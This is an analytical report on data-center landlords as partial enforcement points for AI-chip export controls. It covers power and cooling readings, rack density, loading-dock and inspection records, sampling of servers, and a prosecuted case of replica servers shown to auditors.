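# Colocation Operators and Data-Center Landlords as Partial Enforcement Points for Tenant-Owned AI Chips

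## What does a data-center landlord provide, and who owns the AI chips?

A data center is a building that houses computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling, network lines and physical security. Many of the companies that run data centers are landlords that own none of the computers inside; their tenants bring them. In colocation, a tenant rents a rack, a cage or a room in a building it shares with others. In a wholesale lease, a single tenant usually takes a whole hall or building, pays by the megawatt and stays for years. Both arrangements existed long before the AI boom, but tenants now increasingly bring accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA.

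The United States restricts exports of AI chips, especially to China, but has little control over them once they are abroad. A data-center landlord houses the chips, but how useful it is for enforcing rules depends on which parts of the data center it controls and how many other companies stand between it and the chips' user.

### From the land to the remote user

The bottom layer of a data center is the land and the grid connection. The next is the building, with transformers, batteries and backup generators for power, and chillers and pumps for cooling. The building houses racks, which are steel frames that hold the servers, and the servers contain the AI chips (accelerators). Software runs the servers as one cluster and, if their owner rents them out, divides them among customers. The last layer is the remote users, who send work to the chips over a network and may never learn where the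 building is.

Under a typical colocation contract, the landlord supplies power, cooling, physical security and network connectivity while the tenant keeps control of its equipment, according to *Activating the Colo Model*, a May 2026 guide to these agreements by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The contract reserves a stated amount of "critical power" for the tenant's machines, and the landlord bills for either that amount or the power the tenant actually uses. Landlords also sell cross-connects (cables that link a tenant to telecom carriers or to other tenants in the building) and "remote hands" (technicians who do physical jobs on a tenant's machines when the tenant asks), but none of these services lets the landlord log in to the machines.

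Four arrangements cover most of the market. The table gives the usual division, and individual contracts depart from it.

| Layer | Retail colocation | Wholesale lease | Neocloud in leased halls | Cloud company in its own building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land, building, grid connection | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord | Cloud company |
| Power and cooling plant | Landlord | Landlord, sometimes tenant | Landlord, sometimes neocloud | Cloud company |
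| Racks | Landlord or tenant | Tenant | Neocloud | Cloud company |
| Servers and accelerators | Tenant | Tenant | Neocloud, or a firm that leases chips to it | Cloud company |
| Software that runs the cluster | Tenant | Tenant | Neocloud | Cloud company |
| People who use the chips | Mostly the tenant's own staff | Mostly the tenant's own staff | The neocloud's customers | The company's staff and its customers |

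A neocloud is a company that owns AI chips and rents out their use. Lawyers call this infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning computing power on hardware that the provider controls. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI chips, says the largest neocloud is CoreWeave, with 850 megawatts of active data-center capacity, and that there are at least dozens of others.

Wholesale leases vary in how much the landlord provides. Some tenants rent a "powered shell", a building with a grid connection and little else, and install and run their own electrical and cooling equipment. Their landlord may have no staff near the racks and may control power only at the building's main supply.

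### Chips without a cloud provider

Most proposals for overseeing AI chips rely on cloud companies. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) urged the US government to apply know-your-customer (KYC) rules to these companies, as it already does to banks. Providers would have to establish who each customer is and keep records of it. Above some threshold of computing, they would also report high-risk customers to the government and refuse those it named. The case for using cloud providers as the checkpoint is that they already count each customer's chip-hours for billing and can shut off access at any moment, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export.

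All of that assumes there is a provider. A company that buys its own accelerators and installs them in a rented hall has none, so a rule requiring cloud companies to check their customers doesn't cover it. Egan and Heim saw part of this gap. They define a compute provider as an entity "providing access to computing power and infrastructure", which in most cases means a cloud company, and they leave open a wider reading that would include hardware suppliers and companies' in-house computing. A landlord provides infrastructure but not computing power, so it is unclear whether their definition covers it. The definition clearly covers a neocloud in a leased hall, but the scheme then relies on the neocloud to police its own customers, which does little good if the neocloud is taking part in the evasion.

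In both cases the chips need electricity. A few servers can run in an office basement, but thousands of accelerators need megawatts of power and matching cooling. Most firms that develop AI cannot practically build a site for that, so they rent from a cloud company or a landlord. Grid power reaches a tenant's rack through the landlord's substation, transformers and breakers, or whichever of these the landlord controls under the lease. *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance on how companies finance AI computing, mentions Irish developments that generate their own power, some of which avoid the grid entirely. Those generators still need an operator, which may be an energy company instead of the landlord.

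### How many parties one hall can hold

Tenants often do not own their chips outright. Accelerators are expensive and have an average economic life of three to five years, according to Clifford Chance's *Data Centres & AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026), so neoclouds lease them or borrow against them. CoreWeave's GPU-backed debt grew from $2.3 billion in 2023 to a $7.5 billion facility in 2024. One risk lenders weigh, according to Clifford Chance, is that the GPUs may be in someone else's data center. A landlord owed rent might claim the equipment or deny the lender access to it. Morgan Lewis therefore advises writing lien waivers into the colocation contract, along with clear bailment language, which records that the landlord is holding goods that belong to someone else.

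Suppose a landlord leases a hall to a neocloud, which leases its accelerators from the finance company that owns them. The neocloud sublets spare space in the hall to a company that brings its own servers. The neocloud also rents most of its chips to a large cloud company, which rents them to a start-up in another country. The landlord has a contract only with the neocloud. Such arrangements are ordinary, and Epoch AI notes that Microsoft obtains some of its computing from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. Epoch AI now keeps separate estimates of who owns AI chips and who uses them, and it introduced the estimates of users in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI, for instance, does not own the vast majority of the chips it uses.

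Other companies sometimes back tenants financially. Google has promised to cover the neocloud Fluidstack's lease payments if Fluidstack cannot, and NVIDIA invests in the neocloud Lambda, sells it chips and then rents them back, as Clifford Chance describes. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, reports from NVIDIA's November accounts that the company has $102 billion in cloud and data-center lease commitments, including $32 billion directly with neoclouds. A chipmaker that guarantees a tenant's rent has its own reasons to ask who the tenant is, and probably more leverage than the landlord to get an answer.

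Ownership of the building can be split too. In 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl formed a joint venture around a two-gigawatt project in Louisiana and raised more than $27 billion of debt through a company that Blue Owl created for the purpose. Meta is formally a tenant, with a four-year lease and four-year renewals. But the financing company does not do a landlord's day-to-day work, since it has no guards or engineers at the site. A duty imposed on the building's legal owner could therefore miss the people who run it.

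### How much of it stands in leased buildings

There are decent figures for data centers of every kind. Hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of servers, account for 48% of the world's capacity and own the buildings for almost 60% of that share, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*, with data for the end of 2025. Other companies' colocation makes up another 20%. Together with the capacity hyperscalers lease, this puts roughly two-fifths of all capacity in a landlord's building, up from 32% in 2018, according to the breakdown in CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off*. Hyperscalers account for the whole increase. Their leased share of the world total about doubled, while that of other tenants slipped from 22% to 20%, so the typical megawatt of leased space is now rented by a much bigger company than before.

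DC Byte's *Why the Future of Hyperscale Infrastructure Will Be Hybrid* (2026) breaks down hyperscale capacity by company. Across ten companies, about a third of live capacity was in colocation at the end of 2025 (Synergy's figure of two-fifths presumably covers a different set of companies). Colocation supplied around 40% of capacity for Microsoft, 30% for Amazon's cloud arm, 20% for Google and 12% for Meta. For Oracle, CoreWeave, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, the share was at or close to 100%. The last three are Chinese, so they are the sort of tenant that concerns export-control officials, though Epoch AI thinks that most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China, where American agencies have little power over landlords. Leasing is also becoming more common, with colocation making up 44% of the capacity that the ten companies have under construction or committed.

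None of this is specific to AI, and the data on AI chips are worse. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other 29% or so can't be treated as the landlords' share, because some chips owned by the five are in leased buildings and some of the other owners have their own data centers. Oracle leases its data centers, which is why the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on computing equipment, according to an earnings call cited by Epoch AI. The other owners include national laboratories and companies that run their own halls. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of these smaller owners, and its ownership estimates do not track which country a chip is in, let alone whose building.

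NVIDIA's more recent sales figures show the same division. In the quarter to July 2026, NVIDIA booked $48.7 billion of data-center revenue from hyperscalers and $40.3 billion from a group it calls "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise". For the quarter to October, Tunguz gives $60.1 billion and $47.5 billion. The smaller group, which includes neoclouds and enterprises, thus had a 44% share, up from 31% a year before. This rise is compatible with Epoch AI's trend toward the big five, because Epoch AI counts the stock of chips from several makers, including those that Google and Amazon design for their own use, while NVIDIA reports new sales of its own products. The sales figures don't show where neoclouds and enterprises put their chips, especially as much of the hardware passes through server makers and distributors.

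Nobody has published a good figure for the share of AI chips in leased buildings. If the five big owners keep about a third of their AI chips in leased space, in line with DC Byte's average for all computing, those chips make up nearly a quarter of the world total. Other owners hold the remaining 29% of chips, and anywhere from very few to nearly all of those could be in leased space. That gives a crude range of about a quarter to a little over half, which depends on the weak assumption that the leased share is similar for AI chips and other computing.

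### What the export controls are for

US export controls on AI chips are meant to keep China, and its military in particular, from obtaining the computing power to build and run highly capable AI systems. The government issued the main rules in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These regulations still apply to a controlled chip after it leaves the United States, so a resale between two foreign countries can also require a license. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The Entity List names companies and other parties to whom nobody may supply controlled items without a license.

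There are two ways around these rules. Smugglers can take the chips into China, a trade large enough that Epoch AI estimates it separately. Someone in China can also use chips remotely while they stay in another country, such as Malaysia. In 2023, Egan and Heim found no formal mechanism for overseeing this remote use. A landlord outside China could own the data center from which servers are smuggled, or the one where they keep running for someone in China.

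### Detect, report, cut off

Egan and Heim ask cloud companies to keep records, report, and deny access. With little change, these requirements can serve as a test for any enforcement point, which must be able to detect a breach, report it, and cut it off.

A landlord might detect that a tenant has brought in controlled chips, that chips have left the building, or that a forbidden party is using the ones that remain. Someone at the loading dock can do some of this, but identifying who is using the chips over a network is much harder. Even cloud companies can see only part of what their customers run.

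To make a report that BIS can act on, a landlord needs the name of the company that owns the chips and preferably that of its beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls it. The landlord also needs a legal basis for disclosing information about a customer. Whether current rules provide one is a separate question.

A landlord can cut off a tenant because it controls physical access to the chips and usually their power. Morgan Lewis notes that some contracts already let the landlord suspend or terminate service when a tenant's finances look shaky, and landlords have removed at least one neocloud, Megaspeed, that came under suspicion. But the tenant or its lender still owns the chips and can move them to another data center, whereas a cloud company that cuts off a customer keeps the chips.

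## What do power, cooling and rack density reveal about a tenant's chips?

Landlords measure electricity use to bill for it and to avoid overloading circuits. The same readings are their first evidence of what a tenant has installed. If a landlord knows which chip the tenant uses and the hall is full, it can estimate the number of chips from the power draw to within roughly 15%. If it doesn't know the chip, the estimate can be off by nearly a factor of two, and power draw alone doesn't prove that the machines are accelerators.

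### The lease, the meters and the cooling plant

The power reserved in a tenant's contract gives an upper limit on how many chips the tenant can run. Equinix, one of the largest retail colocation companies, calls this reserved power a "draw cap" and applies it to all the circuits in a deployment together. Under Equinix's *Power Allocation, Usage and Policy Update* (2026), a tenant that exceeds the cap pays extra and must either cut its usage or buy more capacity. Equinix states the cap in kilovolt-amperes (kVA), a unit of electrical load that for modern servers is close to the figure in kilowatts. The cap doesn't show how many chips are actually running, because tenants may reserve power long before their servers arrive, and some never use all of it.

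Meters measure the actual load. Equinix's *Power Draw Data*, a guide to the company's customer portal, describes readings for every cage, cabinet and circuit at 15-minute intervals. The portal highlights readings in yellow if they are within 10% of the cap and in red if they are above it. According to Equinix's *Power Consumption Report Column Definitions*, the readings come from the electrical panel that feeds each circuit, and Equinix can use the 96 daily readings to report average load, peak load and total energy.

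Equinix's wiring ends at the socket where the circuit reaches the rack, and the tenant owns the power strip inside the rack. So Equinix knows how much power a rack draws but not how the load divides among its servers. Readings 15 minutes apart also miss changes within seconds that can be a clue to the workload.

Some retail landlords have less detail than this. A landlord that charges a flat rate for each circuit, one of the pricing models in Telehouse's *Metered Power Solutions*, has no billing reason to record each rack's power use. It may still have the building's main meter, but that reading includes cooling and other building loads. To estimate the IT load, the landlord divides the reading by the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total power to the power that reaches the computers. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, by Donnellan, Lawrence and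 colleagues, found an average PUE of 1.52 among more than 800 data-center owners and operators. At that ratio, 18 MW at the meter means less than 12 MW of computers, so a landlord that forgot to divide would overestimate the number of chips by about half.

In the same survey, 94% of colocation companies record PUE, but only 22% record server utilization, meaning how busy the servers are. Donnellan and colleagues explain that the companies would have to ask their tenants for this data and give a valid reason.

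A wholesale landlord may have much less power data than a retail one, and in a powered shell it may have only a meter on the main supply. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Meta's own data centers and shows how much detail such a landlord would miss. Power enters through main switchboards of about 3 MW each, passes through smaller switchboards and ends at panels of up to 197.5 kW that feed the racks. One of these panels can supply about four racks, or 144 chips. A meter on a main switchboard would measure only the combined power of chips, network switches, storage and cooling equipment.

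A landlord with panel meters can have a more accurate total for a tenant's power use than the tenant's own software gives, though in less detail. Meta's servers, for example, report their power every few seconds, but the readings are consistently too high, so engineers correct them against the sensors on the panels.

Nearly all the electricity a server draws turns into heat, so a landlord can also measure the load through the cooling plant. A landlord that supplies chilled water can calculate the heat from the water's flow rate and how much it warms between going in and coming out. This is most useful in a wholesale hall where the tenant has the electrical meters but the landlord runs the chillers. The chillers' own electricity use is a poorer guide because it varies with the weather. At Meta's site, that use briefly exceeded the planned level in summer.

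### From megawatts to a number of chips

The estimate takes one line:

N = P × u / p

N is the number of accelerators. P is the IT load capacity of the lease, u is the fraction of that capacity in use, and p is the power per accelerator, including its share of server and network power.

An 18 MW lease, the size of one in the Megaspeed case, could power about 14,100 H100 chips, assuming for now that the tenant uses all of it (u = 1). NVIDIA's eight-chip H100 server draws at most 10.2 kW, according to its manual, or 1.275 kW per chip. The newer GB200 comes in racks of 72 chips. Supermicro, which builds such racks, lists 132 kW of power supply for each and an operating draw of 125 to 135 kW. At 132 kW per rack, or 1.83 kW per chip, the same lease could power about 9,800 GB200 chips.

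The hall with fewer chips is faster. Speed is usually measured in calculations per second, here in FP8, a low-precision number format common in AI work. NVIDIA gives 3,958 teraflops (trillion calculations per second) for the H100, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data. Without it, the speed is half as high, according to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, or about 2 petaflops (2,000 teraflops). NVIDIA's *DGX GB200* lists 360 petaflops for a GB200 rack without sparsity, or 5 petaflops per chip. The 14,100 H100s therefore reach about 28,000 petaflops, and the 9,800 GB200s about 49,000.

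A rule that counted chips would wrongly rank the H100 hall above the GB200 hall. Comparing the H100's sparse performance figure with the GB200's dense one would produce the same error, because the H100 hall would appear to reach 56,000 petaflops. When Meta's planners chose their chips, they calculated that 150 MW could power 108,000 H100s or 86,000 GB200s, and that the GB200s, though fewer, would train models 1.9 times as fast in total.

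The hardest part of the formula to estimate is p. The figure of 14,100 is based on server power alone, but a working cluster also needs network switches, storage and management machines. In a design for 1,016 H100s by NVIDIA (2023), the servers produce 90% of the heat. Including the other 10% raises p to 1.42 kW and lowers the count to about 12,700. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses a cruder method, multiplying the chip's rated power by 2.03 to account for all the hardware around it. For the H100, which is rated at 700 watts, this also gives about 1.42 kW. Where owners had published their power, the paper's estimates correlated with it at 0.97. That is encouraging, but AI supercomputers vary so much in size that the estimate for any one of them could still be far off.

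A buyer's specification offers a check that doesn't rely on the chip industry's datasheets. SF Compute's *Colo Requirements* (2026), which lists what a landlord must offer to host the company's machines, allows 2 MW for 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers. That is 1.95 kW per GPU, about 50% more than the H100 server figure, and at that rate 18 MW would power only about 9,200 chips. The specification doesn't name the chip, but nearly 16 kW per eight-chip server suggests a later model than the H100, probably with some reserve on top. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025) reports about 104,000 GB300 chips and up to 240 MW, or 2.3 kW per chip, for a Texas data center that the developer Nscale is building for Microsoft. If the 240 MW includes cooling, the IT load per chip would be lower, perhaps 1.8 kW.

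| Equipment counted | Power per chip (kW) | Chips in 18 MW |
|---|---|---|
| H100, servers only (NVIDIA) | 1.28 | 14,100 |
| H100, with network and storage (NVIDIA) | 1.42 | 12,700 |
| H100, whole site (Ardestani and colleagues) | 1.39 | 13,000 |
| GB200, racks only (Supermicro) | 1.83 | 9,800 |
| GB200 at reduced power, whole site (Ardestani and colleagues) | 1.74 | 10,300 |
| Unnamed GPU, buyer's allowance (SF Compute) | 1.95 | 9,200 |
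| GB300, site maximum (Bloomberg Law) | 2.31 | 7,800 |

Tenants can also change p themselves. Meta's planning formula is a more detailed version of the one above, with the chip's power limit, its share of the rack's other parts and an allowance for the network. Meta's engineers can choose the power limit. A GB200 can draw up to 1,200 watts, but the last few hundred add little speed, so they planned for 960 watts and room for more chips. At full power the site would have held 74,000 GB200s, and at 960 watts it could hold 86,000. A landlord that relied on the rated power would have missed 12,000 chips. (Meta installed about 83,000 in the end, partly because its network switches could not connect more.)

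### How much of the hall is in use

The share in use, u, combines how much equipment the tenant has installed with how hard that equipment is working, which a landlord would like to know separately. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), which calculates electricity from equipment, uses one factor to allow for sites still under construction and another for the average load over a year. If the meter on the 18 MW hall reads 9 MW, the tenant could be running about 7,000 H100s at full power or 14,000 at half power.

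Circuit meters help show how full a hall is. If half the racks draw nothing and the rest draw close to their maximum, the hall is half full. A landlord with only one meter for the hall has to watch for longer and use the peaks, since a tenant with a full hall will probably run most of its machines at once eventually. Equinix's reports include a 30-day average of daily peaks, which suits this purpose better than average power. For some tenants, peak and average power may not differ much. According to NVIDIA's design guide, H100 servers run at or near their peak continuously during AI work, although *Trends in AI Supercomputers* says that a system's average draw is usually only a fraction of its peak.

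Idle machines are easy to miss in power readings, and chips still in their crates draw no power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) puts an idle server's draw at 420 watts, based on the researchers' own tests. At that level, a hundred idle servers would draw about as much as four busy H100 servers.

Even a full hall rarely reaches its power capacity. Meta found that uneven placement of racks left 5 to 10% of its power stranded, because some switchboards had reached their planned limits while others still had room. If the landlord knows a hall is full, a u of about 0.9 is therefore a better starting point than 1.

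### Why dense, liquid-cooled racks suggest accelerators

Any sort of computer could account for a tenant's total power use, so landlords also have reason to look at the power used per rack. AI chips that work on one problem exchange data constantly, which favors short cables and full racks. NVIDIA recommends four H100 servers per rack, for 40.8 kW, and limits the InfiniBand cables (the fast network links between servers) to 50 meters. The GB200 rack is denser, with 72 chips connected so closely that they act as a single GPU.

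Ordinary racks draw far less. The most common density is still 4 to 5 kW, as it has been for more than a decade, according to Donnellan and colleagues. They ask each operator about its typical rack, and the average answer rose from 9 kW in 2025 to 11 kW in 2026, mostly because of a small number of very dense sites. Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* reports higher figures from a survey by AFCOM, an association of data-center professionals, of 16 kW in 2025 and 27 kW in 2026. Part of the gap is probably due to a difference in the questions, because a few AI racks can raise a site's average density substantially without changing its most common rack.

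| Rack | Power (kW) |
|---|---|
| Typical rack without the densest sites, 2025 and 2026 (Donnellan and colleagues) | 7.5 and 7.8 |
| Typical rack at all sites, 2025 and 2026 (Donnellan and colleagues) | 9 and 11 |
| Average rack in AFCOM's survey, 2025 and 2026 (Upsite) | 16 and 27 |
| Air-cooled AI rack, 2026 (SF Compute) | 30 to 60 |
| Rack of 36 GB200s in an air-cooled hall, 2026 (Ardestani and colleagues) | 49 |
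| Rack of 72 GB200s, 2025 (Supermicro) | 125 to 135 |
| Liquid-cooled AI rack, 2026 (SF Compute) | up to 240 |

Three-quarters of the operators in the Uptime survey have no rack of 30 kW or more, and only about one in seven has any above 50 kW. A row of 130 kW racks would therefore stand out in most retail data centers, but not in a new hall that the landlord built for AI, where the landlord would expect them because the tenant ordered that density.

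Denser racks need more cooling. NVIDIA's design guide specifies 157 cubic feet of air a minute for each kilowatt, so a rack of four H100 servers needs about 6,400 cubic feet a minute. At the same rate, a 132 kW rack would need more than 20,000. Ordinary raised-floor cooling cannot remove the heat of even a 40 to 60 kW rack, according to Nautilus' *What Happens to Your Colo Contracts When a Tenant Upgrades*. Nautilus sells cooling systems to landlords, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Meta's engineers also say that a GB200 needs liquid cooling at its full 1,200 watts.

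Tenants that want liquid cooling usually have to involve the landlord before the chips arrive. The work includes laying supply and return pipes, installing leak detection and checking that the floor can bear the weight, and a tenant can do almost none of this alone. Nautilus says standard colocation contracts assume 8 to 12 kW per cabinet, and it advises landlords to require 60 to 90 days' written notice of any major change. The notice is meant to protect the building, but it also gives the landlord a dated statement that dense equipment is coming.

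Tenants often describe their equipment while looking for space, so the landlord does not need to infer it. SF Compute, for example, tells prospective landlords how many GPUs and servers it wants to install, and at what density. Landlords also advertise for such tenants. NVIDIA's *DGX-Ready Colocation Data Centers* lists companies certified by NVIDIA to host its servers, with advertised densities from 35 kW per cabinet at Colovore in Silicon Valley to more than 300 kW per rack at Aligned. A request to one of these companies for 130 kW racks is a fairly clear indication of what the tenant plans to install, though a dishonest tenant can still misstate the model or the owner.

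A data center without water pipes can still house the newest chips. Meta put its GB200s in older halls that have only air cooling. It halved the number of chips per rack to 36 and placed two units beside each rack that circulate liquid past the chips and release the heat into the room. Supermicro sells similar equipment for sites with no water supply. A landlord that checked only for liquid cooling in the building's own system would miss these racks, but a circuit meter would still show their unusually high power draw of 49 kW each.

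### What else gives the same readings

Moderately dense racks are weak evidence of AI chips. When Uptime asked operators what drives their densest racks, about 60% named ordinary enterprise software such as databases. Only 21% named training generative AI, and the same share named running it for users. A 25 kW rack could easily belong to a bank. Above 50 kW, AI training and high-performance computing (scientific and engineering calculations) become the most common drivers. Few explanations are plausible for a 130 kW rack, but they still include a supercomputer for weather or physics.

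Power draw does not reveal which company made an accelerator or whether it is export-controlled. Meta uses the same planning method for its AMD GPUs, its in-house chips and its NVIDIA GPUs. Export rules depend on a chip's performance, destination and recipient, none of which a power meter measures. A hall of older or slower accelerators that need no license can draw as much power as a hall of controlled ones. Most dense halls presumably hold chips that the tenant bought legally, so a landlord that reported every dense hall would send BIS very little useful information.

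Cryptocurrency mining also produces a high, steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a US government count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, the largest at 500 MW. They conclude that even a constant 10 MW load does not identify a site as an AI data center, since smelters, paper mills and large hospitals can look similar in a utility's records. A landlord has an easier task than the utility because it knows that its tenant is not running a smelter, and its staff may be able to recognize mining machines on sight. But the readings alone would not show whether the tenant is mining or running AI chips, and a landlord that leases a powered shell may have little else.

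### How chips can escape notice

A tenant that wanted to avoid attention could start by spreading out its servers. NVIDIA's design guide includes a layout with one H100 server per rack, at 10.2 kW, which is slightly below the average for a typical rack in the 2026 Uptime survey. Filling 18 MW this way takes about 1,760 racks instead of 440, so the tenant pays for much more floor space and longer cables. That would be expensive and odd across a whole hall, but it is cheap for 20 servers, and plenty of honest tenants do it because their building cannot cool denser racks. Uptime Institute (2026) cautions the industry against treating ever-denser racks as inevitable, so a landlord has no good reason to find low density suspicious.

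Splitting the chips among several buildings hides them better, because a smaller data center has fewer outward signs. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs a large chiller plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. (Their round figure of 1 kW per chip is lower than any in the table above, so the real load would probably be nearer 14 MW.) A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. Smaller sites are also more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers in the world above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

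Koopmanschap and Barten consider an inspector looking for hidden sites from outside. A landlord already knows where its building is and who rents it, but it sees only its own tenants. Suppose a company rents 2 MW from each of nine landlords instead of 18 MW from one. Each landlord then houses about 1,600 H100s, by the server-only figure. That is an ordinary deployment, since colocation sites typically range from 500 kW to 20 MW, and none of the nine landlords can see the total. Someone who collected all nine records could add them up, but only if the tenants' names could be traced to the same beneficial owner. A legal duty that began at a fixed number of megawatts would give tenants another reason to split their chips among landlords.

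The chips lose some value because nine separate clusters cannot train one large model as efficiently as a single cluster can. This loss matters less to a tenant that rents out small clusters, and not at all to a smuggler who only needs to store servers until they can be shipped on.

The main sign of smuggling would be a drop in power use. If a tenant removed 1,000 H100s from the 18 MW hall, the load would fall by about 1.3 MW, or 7%. A meter on the main supply would register that, but a quiet week or a maintenance shutdown could look the same. Circuit meters provide better evidence because the circuits feeding about 125 servers would stop drawing power and not resume. But if the tenant plugged in other machines that draw a similar amount, the landlord's power records would look much as they did before.

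## Can a landlord count and identify the chips on its premises?

Power readings can miss a swap of machines, so someone has to inspect the machines or their delivery and removal records. A retail landlord can usually count the servers that pass through its loading dock, and its staff can often tell an AI server from an ordinary one. The landlord needs the tenant's cooperation to confirm the exact model and number of chips. Confirming that they are the same chips an exporter shipped also requires records or software that the landlord doesn't have.

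### From the loading dock to the rack

Suppose a tenant is installing 1,000 H100s in 125 eight-chip servers. Each server weighs about 130 kg, so the delivery weighs more than 16 tonnes, and someone has to book the loading dock for it. A landlord that keeps copies of the carrier's papers will normally have the date, the sender, and the number and weight of the crates, though the papers may describe the contents only as computer equipment. It won't have a count of the chips, because it has little reason to open sealed crates that belong to someone else.

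The landlord also tends to know roughly when the hardware is due. Colocation contracts set a "ready for service" date for the space, and Morgan Lewis warns that missing it can disrupt both parties' supply chains.

How much the landlord learns about a tenant's servers depends heavily on who installs them. If the tenant sends its own technicians, the landlord learns their names from the front desk and their movements from the badge readers. Two weeks of visits by a server maker's installation crew is good evidence of a large installation, but it doesn't reveal what the crew installed. If the tenant orders remote hands instead, the landlord's own technicians mount the servers, connect the cables and can read the maker's label on every machine. No other routine job gives the landlord as good a view of the hardware, but a tenant with something to hide can do the work itself.

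A complete list of those labels would identify the servers but not the GPUs inside them, because the serial number on the casing belongs to the server and each GPU has its own. Reading the GPU serial numbers requires opening the server or logging in to it, and the landlord's staff may do neither without the tenant's permission. The server maker should have a record of which GPUs it installed in each server, so someone with access to those records could use the landlord's list to identify the chips. This match becomes less accurate as technicians replace failed GPUs, because the label on the casing stays the same.

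Equipment leaves through the same dock. To prevent theft, a careful landlord releases a server only if an authorized person at the tenant has approved its removal. The landlord then knows that the tenant wanted the server removed, but the dock record looks the same whether the server is going across town or to China. Morgan Lewis advises landlords and tenants to agree on deadlines for removing equipment when a lease ends, and on fees for staying too long, so a tenant that empties a hall in a week may only be following its contract.

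### What the contract lets staff inspect

Morgan Lewis advises landlords and tenants to define access controls, monitoring protocols and audit rights in the contract, so none of these terms is standard. The tenant often holds the audit rights, which it uses to check that the building meets the security standards the landlord advertises. Landlords normally keep a right to enter the tenant's space for emergencies, safety checks and repairs to the building's own equipment. An engineer who enters to fix a pipe can see the racks, but the right to enter doesn't include a right to open a server or copy down serial numbers, and a tenant could reasonably object to either.

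The layout of the building also limits what staff can see. In a shared room, they walk past the tenant's racks every day and can often see the front panels through perforated doors. If the racks are in a cage, staff are kept a few meters away but can still count them through the mesh unless the tenant has covered it. A single-tenant hall has solid walls, and the tenant may control who is allowed in and post its own guards. The tenants with the most chips tend to rent these halls, so landlords see the least of their hardware. Police have legal powers of entry that landlords lack, and used them to search Megaspeed's Indonesian unit.

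Lenders and insurers are better placed to ask for details. A lender that takes GPUs as collateral needs to know which ones, and Morgan Lewis treats insurance against damage to the tenant's servers as a point for negotiation. Many tenants probably already have a list of serial numbers. A contract could require them to give the landlord a copy and report changes, which would be a very small burden for an honest tenant. The landlord could then check the labels it can see against the list without touching a machine.

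### Four claims, from racks to individual chips

The statement "this hall holds the 1,000 H100s that the exporter shipped" contains four claims. Each needs better evidence than the one above it in the table.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Racks are present | A walk through the hall, dock records, load on the circuits | The racks hold ordinary servers |
| The racks hold accelerators | Server model on the front panel, packing lists, high power per rack | The casings are replicas, or the chips are another model |
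| The model and number are as declared | A random sample of opened servers, or a software inventory run in front of an inspector | The tenant has swapped in other chips of the same model |
| These are the exported units | GPU serial numbers matched with the maker's records, a secret key in each chip, a hardware fingerprint | Someone has forged the labels or copied the keys |

A landlord can support the claim about racks on its own. It can often support the claim about accelerators too, with help from power readings, which can expose an empty casing. A written attestation, which BIS recommends in some cases, can cover all four claims, but it adds no independent evidence if the landlord only repeats what the tenant told it.

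An inspector can check the declared number without opening all 125 servers. Suppose 13 of them are empty casings. If the inspector opens n servers chosen at random, the chance of missing all 13 is

P(miss) = C(112, n) / C(125, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 10 servers opened, the chance of missing every empty casing is 32%. With 25 opened, it falls below 5%. All of this depends on the inspector choosing the servers. If the tenant decides which racks to open, the sample is worth very little.

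Identifying individual chips is a harder technical problem. Current schemes for checking a chip's location use a secret cryptographic key stored on the chip to prove its identity. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access could potentially extract the key, which might let another machine impersonate the chip. They propose recognizing each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. This is promising, but a regulator would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, so even a tiny error rate would produce many false matches.

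### Where visual checks have fallen short

A criminal case in New York shows how far a visual check can mislead. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and large numbers of them went on to China. When the manufacturer audited the company in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas. Prosecutors say the defendants later showed some of the same replicas, with serial-number stickers attached, to Commerce Department inspectors.

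An inspector who counted casings and read labels would have found roughly what the paperwork listed. The replicas only had to pass as servers in storage, where nobody expects a machine to draw power or give off heat. In a data hall, they would have drawn no power, and a landlord with circuit meters could have noticed. Chips are therefore easier to verify once they are installed and running. Buyers sometimes have to store servers while they wait for a data hall, so a rule could allow storage for a limited time and treat longer storage as a reason to inspect more closely.

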